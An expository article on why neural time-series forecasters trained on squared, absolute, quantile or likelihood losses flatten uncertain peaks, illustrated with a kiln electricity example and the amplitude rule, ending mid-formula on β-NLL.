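# How the training loss of a neural forecaster affects whether it flattens peaks or keeps their shape

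## Forecasters, losses and what it means to flatten a peak

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts the future values of a time series, a record of some quantity at regular intervals, from its past values. Examples of time series include hourly electricity use, daily sales and the flow of a river. Many series change little for long stretches and then spike, and forecasters often predict a low, smooth hump where the real series has a tall, narrow peak. One suspected cause is the training loss, the formula that scores the network's output during training. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared several large forecasters and named the effect "regression-to-the-mean bias". Models trained on squared or absolute error predicted a central value when the future was uncertain, while a model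 trained on cross-entropy showed this bias much less. Users can also flatten a forecast by averaging the full range of possible futures a network has learned into one line.

### What goes in and what comes out

A forecaster's context is the stretch of past values it receives, and its horizon is how many steps ahead it forecasts. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) trained network designs from language modelling on time series, with a context of 512 steps and a horizon of 64. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) raised the limits to 8,192 past steps and 1,024 future ones. Both systems are time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without retraining.

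Some forecasters return a point forecast, which is one number per future step. Others also describe the uncertainty. Chronos-2, for example, returns a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. The set includes the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles to cover rare events better.

Forecasters can predict several steps ahead either recursively or directly. A recursive forecaster, such as the original Chronos, predicts one step, adds that prediction to its input, and repeats this until the end of the horizon. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes this as the oldest strategy and attributes its weak results on noisy series to accumulated errors. A direct forecaster, such as Chronos-2, predicts all future steps at once.

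The term "direct" is used a bit loosely. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) first reserves it for networks with a separate output for each future step, then applies it to its own models, which produce the whole horizon in a single pass. The broader sense is more useful for questions about shape, because the important distinction there is whether a model takes its own predictions as input.

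### One distribution, four forecasts

Suppose the electricity meter of a pottery workshop shows one of three values in any hour: 0 kW when nobody is in, 2 kW when the lights and wheels are on, and 10 kW when the kiln fires. Given the past week of readings, the probabilities of these values for the next hour are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The possible values and their probabilities make up the conditional distribution given the context, which here is the past week of readings.

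A readout is a rule for getting a single number from the distribution, and four are common. The mean is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.6 kW, a reading that the meter never shows. The median is 2 kW, and the most probable value is 0 kW. A random sample is 10 kW in three draws out of ten on average, and 0 or 2 kW otherwise. All four readouts use the same distribution for the kiln, but only the random sample ever produces the full 10 kW peak.

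For a forecast several steps ahead, the complete forecast is a joint distribution over future curves, which includes how the values at different hours depend on each other. Each sample from it is an entire curve. Means and medians are usually computed separately for each step, and the line joining them may not resemble any curve the series could follow.

A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much the choice of readout can matter. The series was a volatile daily asset value whose median each day was only 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster who knew the process exactly and announced the true conditional mean had an average absolute error of 0.97 over 100,000 forecasts. A "pessimist" who announced 0.05 every day did slightly better, at 0.96. When the first forecaster announced the conditional median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concluded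 that asking for "some" point forecast and then scoring it with "some" error measure is not meaningful.

### The losses

A neural forecaster is trained on stretches of series whose continuation is known. The network produces an output from the context, and the loss compares that output with the real continuation to give a single number, where lower is better. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this number. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos for 200,000 such steps, with 256 sequences in each. In the formulas below, $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ is the point forecast.

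Squared error (MSE) averages the squared gaps:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

If the workshop's forecast is 4 kW for each of two hours and the meter then reads 10 kW and 2 kW, the errors are 6 kW and 2 kW. Their squares are 36 and 4, so the MSE is 20, and the larger error accounts for nine tenths of the total squared error. The conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast.

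Absolute error drops the square:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

The same two hours give (6 + 2)/2 = 4 kW, and the large miss now supplies three quarters.

Quantile loss is a tilted absolute error. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat y)=\big(\mathbf{1}\{\hat y\ge y\}-\tau\big)(\hat y-y),$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the forecast is at or above the outcome and for zero otherwise. At $\tau=0.9$ the forecast of 4 costs 5.4 when the outcome is 10, and 0.2 when the outcome is 2. A kilowatt too low costs nine times as much as a kilowatt too high, which pushes the best forecast up to the 0.9 quantile. At $\tau=0.5$ the tilt disappears, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

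These losses all score a number. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a whole predicted distribution, by the probability or density $p$ that it gave to what happened:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\log p(y\mid\text{context})$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the negative log-likelihood is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the predicted mean is 4 kW and the outcome is 10 kW, the loss is 3.43 with $\sigma=4$ kW and 6.11 with an overconfident $\sigma=2$ kW. If the outcome were exactly 4 kW, the narrower distribution would have the lower loss, 1.61 against 2.31.

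Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives squared error from this formula. If $\sigma$ is fixed, only the squared term depends on the forecast, so minimising the NLL is the same as minimising the MSE. One can therefore infer little from the phrase "trained on likelihood" without knowing which distributions the network can express.

Cross-entropy is the NLL for values in bins. Chronos divides each series by the mean absolute value of its context, cuts the range from −15 to +15 into equal bins, and treats each bin as a word in a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, two of which are reserved for padding and for the end of the series. With $p_k$ as the predicted probability of bin $k$, the loss at one step is

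$$-\sum_k \mathbf{1}\{y\text{ in bin }k\}\,\log p_k$$

and only the bin that contains the outcome contributes. If the kiln fires and the forecaster had given that bin 0.3, the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. Had it given 0.03, the loss would be 3.51. Shifting probability between the 0 kW bin and the 2 kW bin would leave either figure unchanged, although 2 is closer to 10 than 0 is. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the loss ignores distance in this way and rely on the training data to teach the network which bins are neighbours. The binning also puts a ceiling on peaks: a spike above fifteen times the context's mean absolute value lands in the top bin and comes back cut to that height.

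The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a whole distribution too, but it does take distance into account. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the predicted probability of a value no higher than $z$, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the prediction. For the workshop with an outcome of 10 kW, a draw differs from the outcome by 6.4 kW on average and two draws differ from each other by 4.32 kW on average, so the score is 6.4 − 4.32/2 = 4.24 kW. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), subtracting half the spread means that the score penalizes spread only where the outcomes do not fill it. A point forecast has no spread,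 so its CRPS is the absolute error, which is 6.4 kW for the mean readout of 3.6 kW.

CRPS and quantile loss are closely related, and Ansari and colleagues say that many papers use the two names interchangeably. They evaluated Chronos with a weighted quantile loss at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Three things called smoothing an outlier

The phrase "smoothing an outlier" covers three situations, and advice that suits one of them can do harm in another.

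Suppose a hundred training hours share the same context. Ninety-nine of them continue with 2 kW, but in the last one a faulty meter recorded an outlier of 500 kW. Squared error pulls the forecast towards the average of all hundred, 6.98 kW, while absolute error leaves it at 2 kW. Berzal calls absolute error robust in this ordinary sense. Squared error smooths *least* here, because the outlier raises its forecast.

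Outliers can also appear in the context, the input that a trained model forecasts from. Yu and colleagues tested several models on a sine wave with injected outliers, repeating each test 30 times. Chronos-Bolt, a variant of Chronos that takes its input as continuous numbers and trains on quantile loss, forecast worse as the outliers grew, because large inputs dominated its internal representation of the context. Chronos, which converts its input to bins, did better when the contamination was mild. Patch size, the number of consecutive values a network takes in as one unit, also mattered. When there were many outliers, a Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 filtered them out better than one that took in a single value at a time. These results come mostly from how the networks process their input and have little to do with the loss.

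The remaining case is a real future peak that the forecaster can't predict with certainty from the context. The kiln's peaks are not unusual, since it fires in three out of ten such hours, but the forecaster must still predict the next hour without knowing whether it will fire. Squared error has a reputation for flattening peaks in this case, which is the main subject from here on. Switching to absolute error because it is "better with outliers" flattens the kiln's peak further, lowering the forecast from 3.6 kW to 2 kW.

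In practice the cases can overlap, because uncertainty about whether past outliers belong to the pattern can become uncertainty about a future peak. In the sine-wave test, Chronos's results varied more from run to run than Chronos-Bolt's. Yu and colleagues say this is because Chronos occasionally forecast an outlier when the context didn't make clear whether the earlier ones were part of the pattern.

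### Sharp curves and sharp distributions

"Sharp" also has two meanings. In everyday talk about forecasts, a sharp curve has full-sized peaks. In statistics, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the predicted distribution, so a narrower distribution is sharper. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration is the statistical agreement between predicted distributions and outcomes. Gneiting and his colleagues recommend seeking the narrowest distributions that remain calibrated.

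A forecast can fit one meaning and not the other. If a forecaster assigns nearly all its probability to a quiet night, its distribution is very narrow and its line is flat, and both are right. If it can barely predict when the kiln will fire, its distribution is wide, but a sample from it still has a spike of the full 10 kW.

One of their simulated examples illustrates the statistical sense. Each day, a state $\mu$ is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster is given $\mu$ and predicts the outcome's bell curve for that day. The "climatological" forecaster doesn't use $\mu$ and predicts the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Both pass the standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted quantiles. The ideal forecaster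 is sharper because its predicted distribution has a standard deviation of 1 rather than 1.41.

### The amplitude ratio

The simplest measure of flattening is the amplitude ratio:

$$\text{amplitude ratio}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the forecasts}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcomes}}$$

A value below 1 means that the forecasts vary less than the observed values. *Radar Maxima* (2025), on forecasts of heavy rain, calls the same fraction "normalised sharpness" but applies it to predicted probabilities that rainfall will exceed 5 mm per hour, rather than to a forecast curve in the units of the data.

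Suppose that the workshop's meter reads 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 over five hours. Four possible forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast (kW) | Amplitude ratio | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | 0.27 | 9.2 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 5, 5, 15, 5, 5 | 1 | 25 |

The low hump has the best squared error but a poor ratio. The spike that comes an hour early has a perfect ratio but the worst squared error, because it incurs a double penalty, once for the missed peak and once for the false one. Errors in timing don't affect the ratio, and neither does a wrong overall level, as the last row shows. A forecast that jitters a little every hour can also have the same standard deviation as one with a single tall spike. If an analyst pools many series with different average levels, the differences between the levels can push the ratio close to 1 even when every individual forecast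 is a flat line.

A ratio below 1 is not by itself a sign of a bad forecaster. In the example from Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's daily mean has a standard deviation of 1 while the outcomes have 1.41, a ratio of 0.71, and no better forecaster is possible. The climatological forecaster's mean never changes, so its ratio is 0. If both forecasters issue random samples instead of means, both have a ratio of 1, even though the climatological forecaster ignores the state of the day.

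## Why squared and absolute error flatten uncertain peaks

The ideal forecaster's amplitude ratio of 0.71 comes from using the mean as the forecast, not from any property of neural networks. A network that learns well from squared error makes the same forecast. Training on absolute error leads to the median instead, which can be even flatter.

### The best single number

Fix one context, and let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome with mean $m$. For any forecast $a$, write the error as $(Y-m)+(m-a)$, then square it and take the average:

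$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(m-a)^2$$

The cross term disappears because $Y-m$ averages zero. The forecast affects only $(m-a)^2$, which reaches zero at $a=m$. For the pottery workshop's next hour (0, 2 or 10 kW, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent), the variance is 18.24, which is also the expected squared error of forecasting the mean, 3.6 kW. Forecasting the full 10 kW raises the expected squared error to 18.24 + 6.4², or 59.2.

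For absolute error, consider what happens when the forecaster raises $a$ slightly. The error grows if the outcome lies below $a$ and shrinks if it lies above, so

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}|Y-a|=P(Y<a)-P(Y>a)$$

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more probability lies above the forecast than below it, so the best forecast is the median. For the workshop, 60 percent of the probability lies above any forecast between 0 and 2 kW, but only 30 percent lies above one between 2 and 10 kW. The best forecast is therefore 2 kW, with an expected error of 3.2 kW, compared with 3.6 kW for a forecast of 0 and 6.4 kW for a forecast of 10 kW.

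The median does not depend on the height of the kiln's peak. If the kiln drew 1,000 kW instead of 10, the median would still be 2 kW, but the mean would rise to 300.6 kW.

Training averages the loss over many contexts, but a flexible enough network can give each context its own forecast, so the best overall solution is the best forecast for each context. Each step of the horizon can also be optimized separately, because MSE and MAE add up errors step by step. The best forecast for three o'clock depends only on the possible values at three o'clock and their probabilities. If a potter always fires the kiln exactly once in an afternoon, that fact affects the best forecast only through the probabilities it implies for each hour.

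*Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next value is either $\mu-d$ or $\mu+d$, with equal probability. Like the workshop's 3.6 kW, the mean $\mu$ never occurs, yet predicting it gives the lowest expected squared error, $d^2$. The expected absolute error is $d$ for every forecast from $\mu-d$ to $\mu+d$, though such exact ties are rare.

### A peak in one of five hours

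Now suppose the potter will fire the kiln in exactly one of the next five hours, each equally likely. The meter will read 10 kW in that hour and 0 in the other four.

A forecast of 2 kW in every hour is off by 8 kW in the firing hour and by 2 kW in each of the other four. Its squared errors add up to 64 + 4 × 4 = 80, whichever hour the potter picks. A forecast of zero in every hour is wrong only in the firing hour, where its squared error is 100. A forecast of a full 10 kW spike at a guessed hour has no error if the guess is right, which happens one time in five. Otherwise it has a squared error of 100 for the missed peak and another 100 for the false one, so its expected squared error is 0.8 × 200 = 160.

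| Forecast for the five hours | Expected total squared error | Expected total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kW in every hour | 80 | 16 |
| 0 kW in every hour | 100 | 10 |
| 10 kW in one guessed hour, 0 elsewhere | 160 | 16 |

The flat line at 2 kW has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast, because 2 kW is the mean for each hour. A single spike with zeros around it still does worse, even at its best height, which is also 2 kW and gives a total expected squared error of 96.

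Under absolute error, the best forecast is a flat zero with no peak. The value at each hour has an 80 percent chance of being zero, so its median is zero.

The error of 200 for a mistimed spike is an example of the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that weather forecasters have long known it from storms that a model predicts correctly but puts in the wrong place. It also applies to errors in time. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes a household forecast whose peak has the right size and duration but comes half an hour early, and reports that a flat forecast can beat a better informed, peaky one on absolute error. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) finds that CRPS is also sensitive to the double penalty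 when summed point by point.

One error measure in the household literature raises errors to the fourth power to give peaks more weight. For the kiln, the exponent alone would raise the best forecast from 2 kW to about 3.9 kW in every hour, leaving it just as flat.

The vanishing peak is a familiar problem in forecasting sales of slow-moving products. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, a book chapter, cites Steve Morlidge's warning that if at least half of the periods have no sales, forecasting zero every time gives the lowest average absolute error, however large the other sales are. This holds only if the forecaster can't tell in advance which periods will have sales. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends squared error as usually the better option for such series, because the non-zero values matter. For the kiln, squared error would bring back the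 average level of 2 kW but not the peak.

### The amplitude rule

How much flattening squared error produces depends on how well the forecasts track the outcomes. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes have the same mean, that their correlation is $r$, and that $A$ is the amplitude ratio. Expanding the square and dividing by the variance of the outcomes gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}=A^2+1-2rA=(A-r)^2+1-r^2$$

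The relative error is lowest when the amplitude ratio $A$ equals the correlation $r$. With a correlation of 0.6, the error is 0.64 at an amplitude ratio of 0.6 and 0.80 at full amplitude. A flat line at the mean has an error of 1. At full amplitude the error is $2-2r$, so a full-amplitude forecast beats the flat line only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

Researchers in several fields have arrived at this rule. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) derived it for river-flow models in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, building on Murphy's 1988 decomposition. Subich and colleagues derived it for weather models and used it to explain why training on squared error smooths the models' forecasts. Antonio (2026) presents it as an example of the double penalty in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*,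 and adds that the best amplitude is zero when the correlation is negative.

In these derivations the amplitude varies while the correlation stays fixed, and one might ask whether a real forecaster can change one without the other. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive constant does exactly that. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, build their Proposition 4.1 on this step. After subtracting the means, they look for the constant $s$ that minimises the squared error of $s\hat y$. The answer is the ordinary regression slope,

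$$s^\star=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}$$

and the amplitude ratio of the rescaled forecast is

$$\frac{|s^\star|\,\mathrm{sd}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}=\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y,y)|}{\mathrm{sd}(\hat y)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}=|r|$$

The result does not assume bell curves or a particular kind of model, but it applies to a forecast after the best rescaling. A network's raw output follows the rule only to the extent that training has brought it close to the lowest possible squared error. If the network was trained on a different objective, its output can have almost any amplitude.

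Gupta and colleagues tuned a runoff model for the Pitten River in Austria to maximize Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard score in hydrology that equals one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the observed flow. The tuned model roughly followed the rule, with an amplitude ratio of 0.90 and a correlation with the observed flow of 0.86.

They also fitted regression lines to the same data in both directions. Regressing observed flow on simulated flow gave a slope of 0.96, so on average the simulated values were nearly right. Regressing simulated flow on observed flow gave a slope of only 0.77, so the simulation underestimated high flows and overestimated low ones.

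The kiln example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the context now reveals a favourite hour, with a 60 percent chance of firing, and the other four hours have a 10 percent chance each. The mean forecast is 6 kW in the favourite hour and 1 kW in each of the others. When the forecast is 6 kW, the actual load is also 6 kW on average. But in the hours when the kiln fired, the average forecast was 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 kW, against a true load of 10 kW. The forecasts are therefore unbiased when grouped by forecast value, but a grid operator checking how well they had warned of past peaks would find them far too low.

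The amplitude rule holds in the same example. A full 10 kW spike in the favourite hour has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so the rule halves each hour's distance from the 2 kW average. This gives 6 kW in the favourite hour and 1 kW in the others, which is the mean forecast.

### Lowest error and full spread don't go together

The amplitude rule by itself leaves open how high the correlation can go. For that one needs the law of total variance. Let the context $X$ vary from case to case, and let $m(X)$ be the conditional mean. The remainder $Y-m(X)$ averages zero in every context, so it has no correlation with $m(X)$, and the two variances add:

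$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(m(X)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The variance of $m(X)$ is the part of the outcomes' variation that the context predicts. The average conditional variance is the part that remains when the context is known. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, call the unpredictable share the conditional uncertainty gap:

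$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The gap is 0 when the context determines the outcome and 1 when the conditional mean is the same in every context. Since the conditional mean has a variance of $(1-\mathrm{Gap})\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, its amplitude ratio is $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{Gap}}$. In the earlier bell-curve example, the state of the day contributed a variance of 1 to a total of 2, so the gap was 0.5 and the ratio was 0.71.

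The square root makes the flattening milder than the gap between predictable and unpredictable variance might suggest. Wan and colleagues point out that a forecast can still reach a correlation of about 0.10 even if the predictable variance is only a hundredth of the unpredictable variance.

Green and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns deterministic predictors, which always return the same forecast for the same context. If the outcomes have finite, positive variance and the gap is above zero, no such predictor can both minimise squared error and produce forecasts with the same distribution as the outcomes.

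The proof is short. For any deterministic predictor $f$, averaging the earlier formula over contexts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-m(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

Only $f=m$ minimizes the squared error. Whenever the gap is above zero, $m(X)$ has a smaller variance than $Y$, so they can't have the same distribution. Any predictor whose forecasts do have the outcomes' distribution therefore differs from $m(X)$ in some contexts, and its squared error is strictly higher.

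"Distribution" here means all the values at a given horizon, pooled over every context. This test is lenient because a forecaster could pass it with spikes of the right size and frequency that always came at the wrong time. Green and colleagues chose it partly because a forecaster that fails it also fails every stricter test, such as matching the distribution of whole curves.

The theorem also covers random forecasts. If a random forecast has no information about the outcome beyond the context, it can replace $f(X)$ in the formula, so its expected squared error can't fall below that of the mean. A random draw from the true conditional distribution has the same variance as the outcome, and this added variance makes its expected squared error exactly twice the minimum. This is why the guessed spike in the five-hour example has an expected squared error of 160, compared with 80 for the flat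 line at 2 kW.

Researchers in image restoration had already encountered this trade-off, since the image with the lowest squared error is often blurry. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that restored images can match the right distribution with at most twice the minimum squared error, and that random sampling achieves this with exactly twice the minimum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that other methods can often match the distribution with less error.

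If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves and the best forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, its relative squared error is 0.64, compared with 1.28 for a random sample from the predicted distribution. Stretching the best forecast until its amplitude ratio is 1 raises its error to only 0.80 and gives the forecasts the same distribution as the outcomes. However, the stretched forecast overreacts, so it is too high on average on days when the context points to a high value.

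### Larger networks and predictable peaks

A larger network or longer training can reduce only the distance between $f(X)$ and $m(X)$ in the formula for the squared error of $f$. Neither changes the average conditional variance, which Wan and colleagues describe as a floor on the error of any forecast made from the same information. As a network improves, its forecast moves closer to the conditional mean. If the context gives no information about when the kiln will fire, a perfect network predicts 2 kW in all five hours.

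Some flattened forecasts are still avoidable. Wan and colleagues split the correlation between forecast and outcome into two factors. The first is the correlation between the forecast and the conditional mean, which a better model can raise as far as 1. The second is a ceiling, equal to $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{Gap}}$ in Green and colleagues' terms, which depends only on the series and the information available. For example, a small network that fails to learn a weekly pattern may flatten a peak that a larger one would predict in full.

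When Subich and colleagues trained a version of the weather model GraphCast, the model first smoothed away fine detail, then regained some of it as its predictions of that detail improved.

Raising the ceiling requires better information about the future, such as the potter's booking calendar in the kiln example. The table shows the best forecast for the five hours as the probability of the most likely hour rises, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other four.

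| Chance of firing in the likeliest hour | Lowest squared error (kW) | Amplitude ratio | Lowest absolute error (kW) | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 9, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.88 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

A peak that the context fully predicts keeps its full height under either loss. If electricity demand rises at six every evening, the forecast will rise too, flattened only to the extent that the size and timing of the rise are uncertain. Wan and colleagues saw this kind of contrast in financial data, where forecasts of stock returns were nearly flat but forecasts of trading volume for the same stocks largely weren't. Values further ahead also tend to be less predictable. In an artificial system that Green and colleagues simulated,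 the gap grew from 0.05 at 20 steps ahead to 0.87 at 200, which would lower the amplitude ratio of a perfect mean forecast from 0.97 to 0.36.

Under squared error, the forecast peak grows steadily with its probability. Under absolute error, it is absent until the probability passes one half and then appears at full height. Absolute error therefore flattens unlikely peaks more than squared error does, and likely peaks less. But with a 60 percent chance, the full spike in the second row will still be in the wrong hour four times out of ten.

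Squared and absolute error often lead to the same forecast. Wan and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty is symmetric around the conditional mean, as with a bell curve, the median equals the mean and the amplitude rule applies to both. If an outcome is as likely to land 3 kW above its expected level as 3 kW below, switching from squared to absolute error doesn't change the best forecast.

### Large errors carry more weight, yet peaks come out low

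Gupta and colleagues found that tuning on Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency tends to make peak flows too low. *RiverFormer* (2026), which presents a neural forecaster for river flow, notes that errors at high flow strongly influence this score because it uses squared errors. The two findings seem to contradict each other, since one might expect training on squared error to prioritize getting the peaks right.

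Both observations hold for the kiln. With the flat forecast of 2 kW, the firing hour contributes 64 of the total squared error of 80, yet 2 kW is still the best forecast. Over five typical afternoons, the kiln fires in a given hour on one afternoon and stays off in that hour on the other four. During training, each afternoon pulls the forecast towards its own value with a strength proportional to its error. At 2 kW, the single firing pulls upwards with a strength of 8 and the four quiet afternoons pull downwards with a strength of 2 each, so the pulls cancel.

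Absolute error gives every miss the same pull on the forecast, whatever its size, so the four quiet afternoons outweigh the one firing and the forecast falls to zero. Squared error gives large misses more weight, which raises the forecast from 0 to 2 kW. It can't raise the forecast to 10 kW on the afternoon of the firing alone, because the context doesn't distinguish that afternoon from the others.

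If the kiln drew 20 kW, the best forecast under squared error would double to 4 kW. This shows squared error's sensitivity to extreme values, but the forecast is still only a fifth of the peak. The faulty meter's 500 kW reading raised its forecast in the same way, but that forecast would still have been far too low to warn of a real 500 kW peak.

Giving peaks even more weight in the loss also fails to restore their shape. If an engineer multiplied the squared error by four whenever the kiln fired, the best forecast would rise to 5 kW in all five hours. It would still be flat, and its total would be two and a half times the workshop's average electricity use over those hours.

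## What likelihood training learns, and how the readout decides the shape

Reweighting squared error can't restore the kiln's spike, because the network still outputs only one number per hour. A network trained on likelihood outputs a distribution, and some families of distribution can represent a quiet hour and a firing as separate possibilities. But even a network that has learned the right distribution will produce a flat line under some readouts.

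### Gaussian likelihood with a fixed spread

A network that gives every predicted normal distribution the same standard deviation $\sigma$ learns the same forecast as it would under squared error, as the formula for the Gaussian likelihood showed. This holds even if $\sigma$ is fitted during training, as long as it is the same for every context. Berzal also derives absolute error from the Laplace distribution, which has a pointed top and heavier tails. A network trained on likelihood can therefore learn either of the flat kiln forecasts, 2 kW in every hour or zero in every hour.

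Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Uncertainty* that standard variational autoencoders for time series, which forecast through a random internal code, assume a Gaussian with fixed variance. The likelihood part of these models' loss is therefore plain squared error.

The fitted $\sigma$ does at least allow sampling. For the kiln's five hours, the best Gaussian has a mean of 2 kW and a standard deviation of 4 kW, and draws from it have an amplitude ratio of 1. But the draws don't resemble the kiln's load, since about 31 percent are negative and 56 percent lie between 1 and 9 kW, a range where the meter has no readings.

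### Letting the network learn the spread

Now let the network output a standard deviation for each context as well as a mean. For one context with true mean $m$ and variance $V$, the expected loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{V+(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is lowest at $\mu=m$ and $\sigma^2=V$, so a perfectly trained network predicts the same means as before, 2 kW in all five hours. Any difference must come from imperfect training or from a network that can't output the best values for every context.

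Such differences do arise, because the loss pulls on the mean with a different strength in each context. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

so a miss counts for less where the network already predicts a wide spread. Suppose a single outcome misses the predicted mean by $r$, and the network can set $\sigma$ for that outcome alone. The best choice is $\sigma=|r|$, which leaves a loss of $\log|r|$ plus a constant. If the miss grows from 10 kW to 100 kW, its squared error rises from 100 to 10,000, but this loss rises by only 2.3.

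For example, suppose a network can set different spreads for quiet and busy hours but must use the same mean for both. Quiet hours average 2 kW with a standard deviation of 1 kW, busy hours average 6 kW with a standard deviation of 4 kW, and the two are equally common. Squared error puts the shared mean at 4 kW. The Gaussian likelihood puts it at about 2.1 kW and widens the busy-hour standard deviation to 5.6 kW to compensate. The forecast mean is then further below the busy-hour average than it is under squared error.

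Wang and colleagues regard this weighting as an advantage. In a simplified setting where calm and volatile regimes alternate, they show that the likelihood weights each observation by the inverse of its variance when the variances are known. Squared error is still unbiased in that setting but uses the data less efficiently. Their forecaster, VolDy-VAE, keeps its mean near the predictable course of the series and uses the uncertainty band to account for volatile deviations. This suits someone who wants a stable central line, but not someone who wants the line to rise with the spikes.

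The logarithm also gives less protection against outliers than it seems to, because the network has to recognise from the context that one is likely. In the earlier example of the faulty meter, the same context was followed by 2 kW in 99 hours and by 500 kW in one. The best Gaussian for that context still has a mean of 6.98 kW, and its standard deviation is about 50 kW.

### When the spread covers for a bad mean

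In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks on what should have been an easy target, a sine wave with amplitude 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but the one trained with the learned-variance Gaussian likelihood still had not fitted the whole wave after 10 million.

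Early in training, the network fits roughly the best straight line and widens its predicted spread to match the errors. Positive and negative errors balance around that line, so little pushes the mean away from it. Eventually the network starts to fit the wave at one end. The predicted variance there shrinks, which strengthens the gradient from those points, and they soon dominate training. The average squared error is about 0.08 where the forecast is still a flat line at zero and 0.0001 where the fit is good. If the predicted variances match these errors, the loss weights an error in the well-fitted region 800 times as heavily as the same error in the flat region.

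The model forecasts the unfitted part of the wave as a flat line with a wide band around it, which looks just like the forecast for an unpredictable stretch. But this wave was almost fully predictable, and a model trained on squared error learned it. Training on likelihood can therefore flatten a peak that training on squared error would have kept.

Seitzer and colleagues' repair, β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each point by a power of its predicted variance:

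$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\big\rfloor\left(\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

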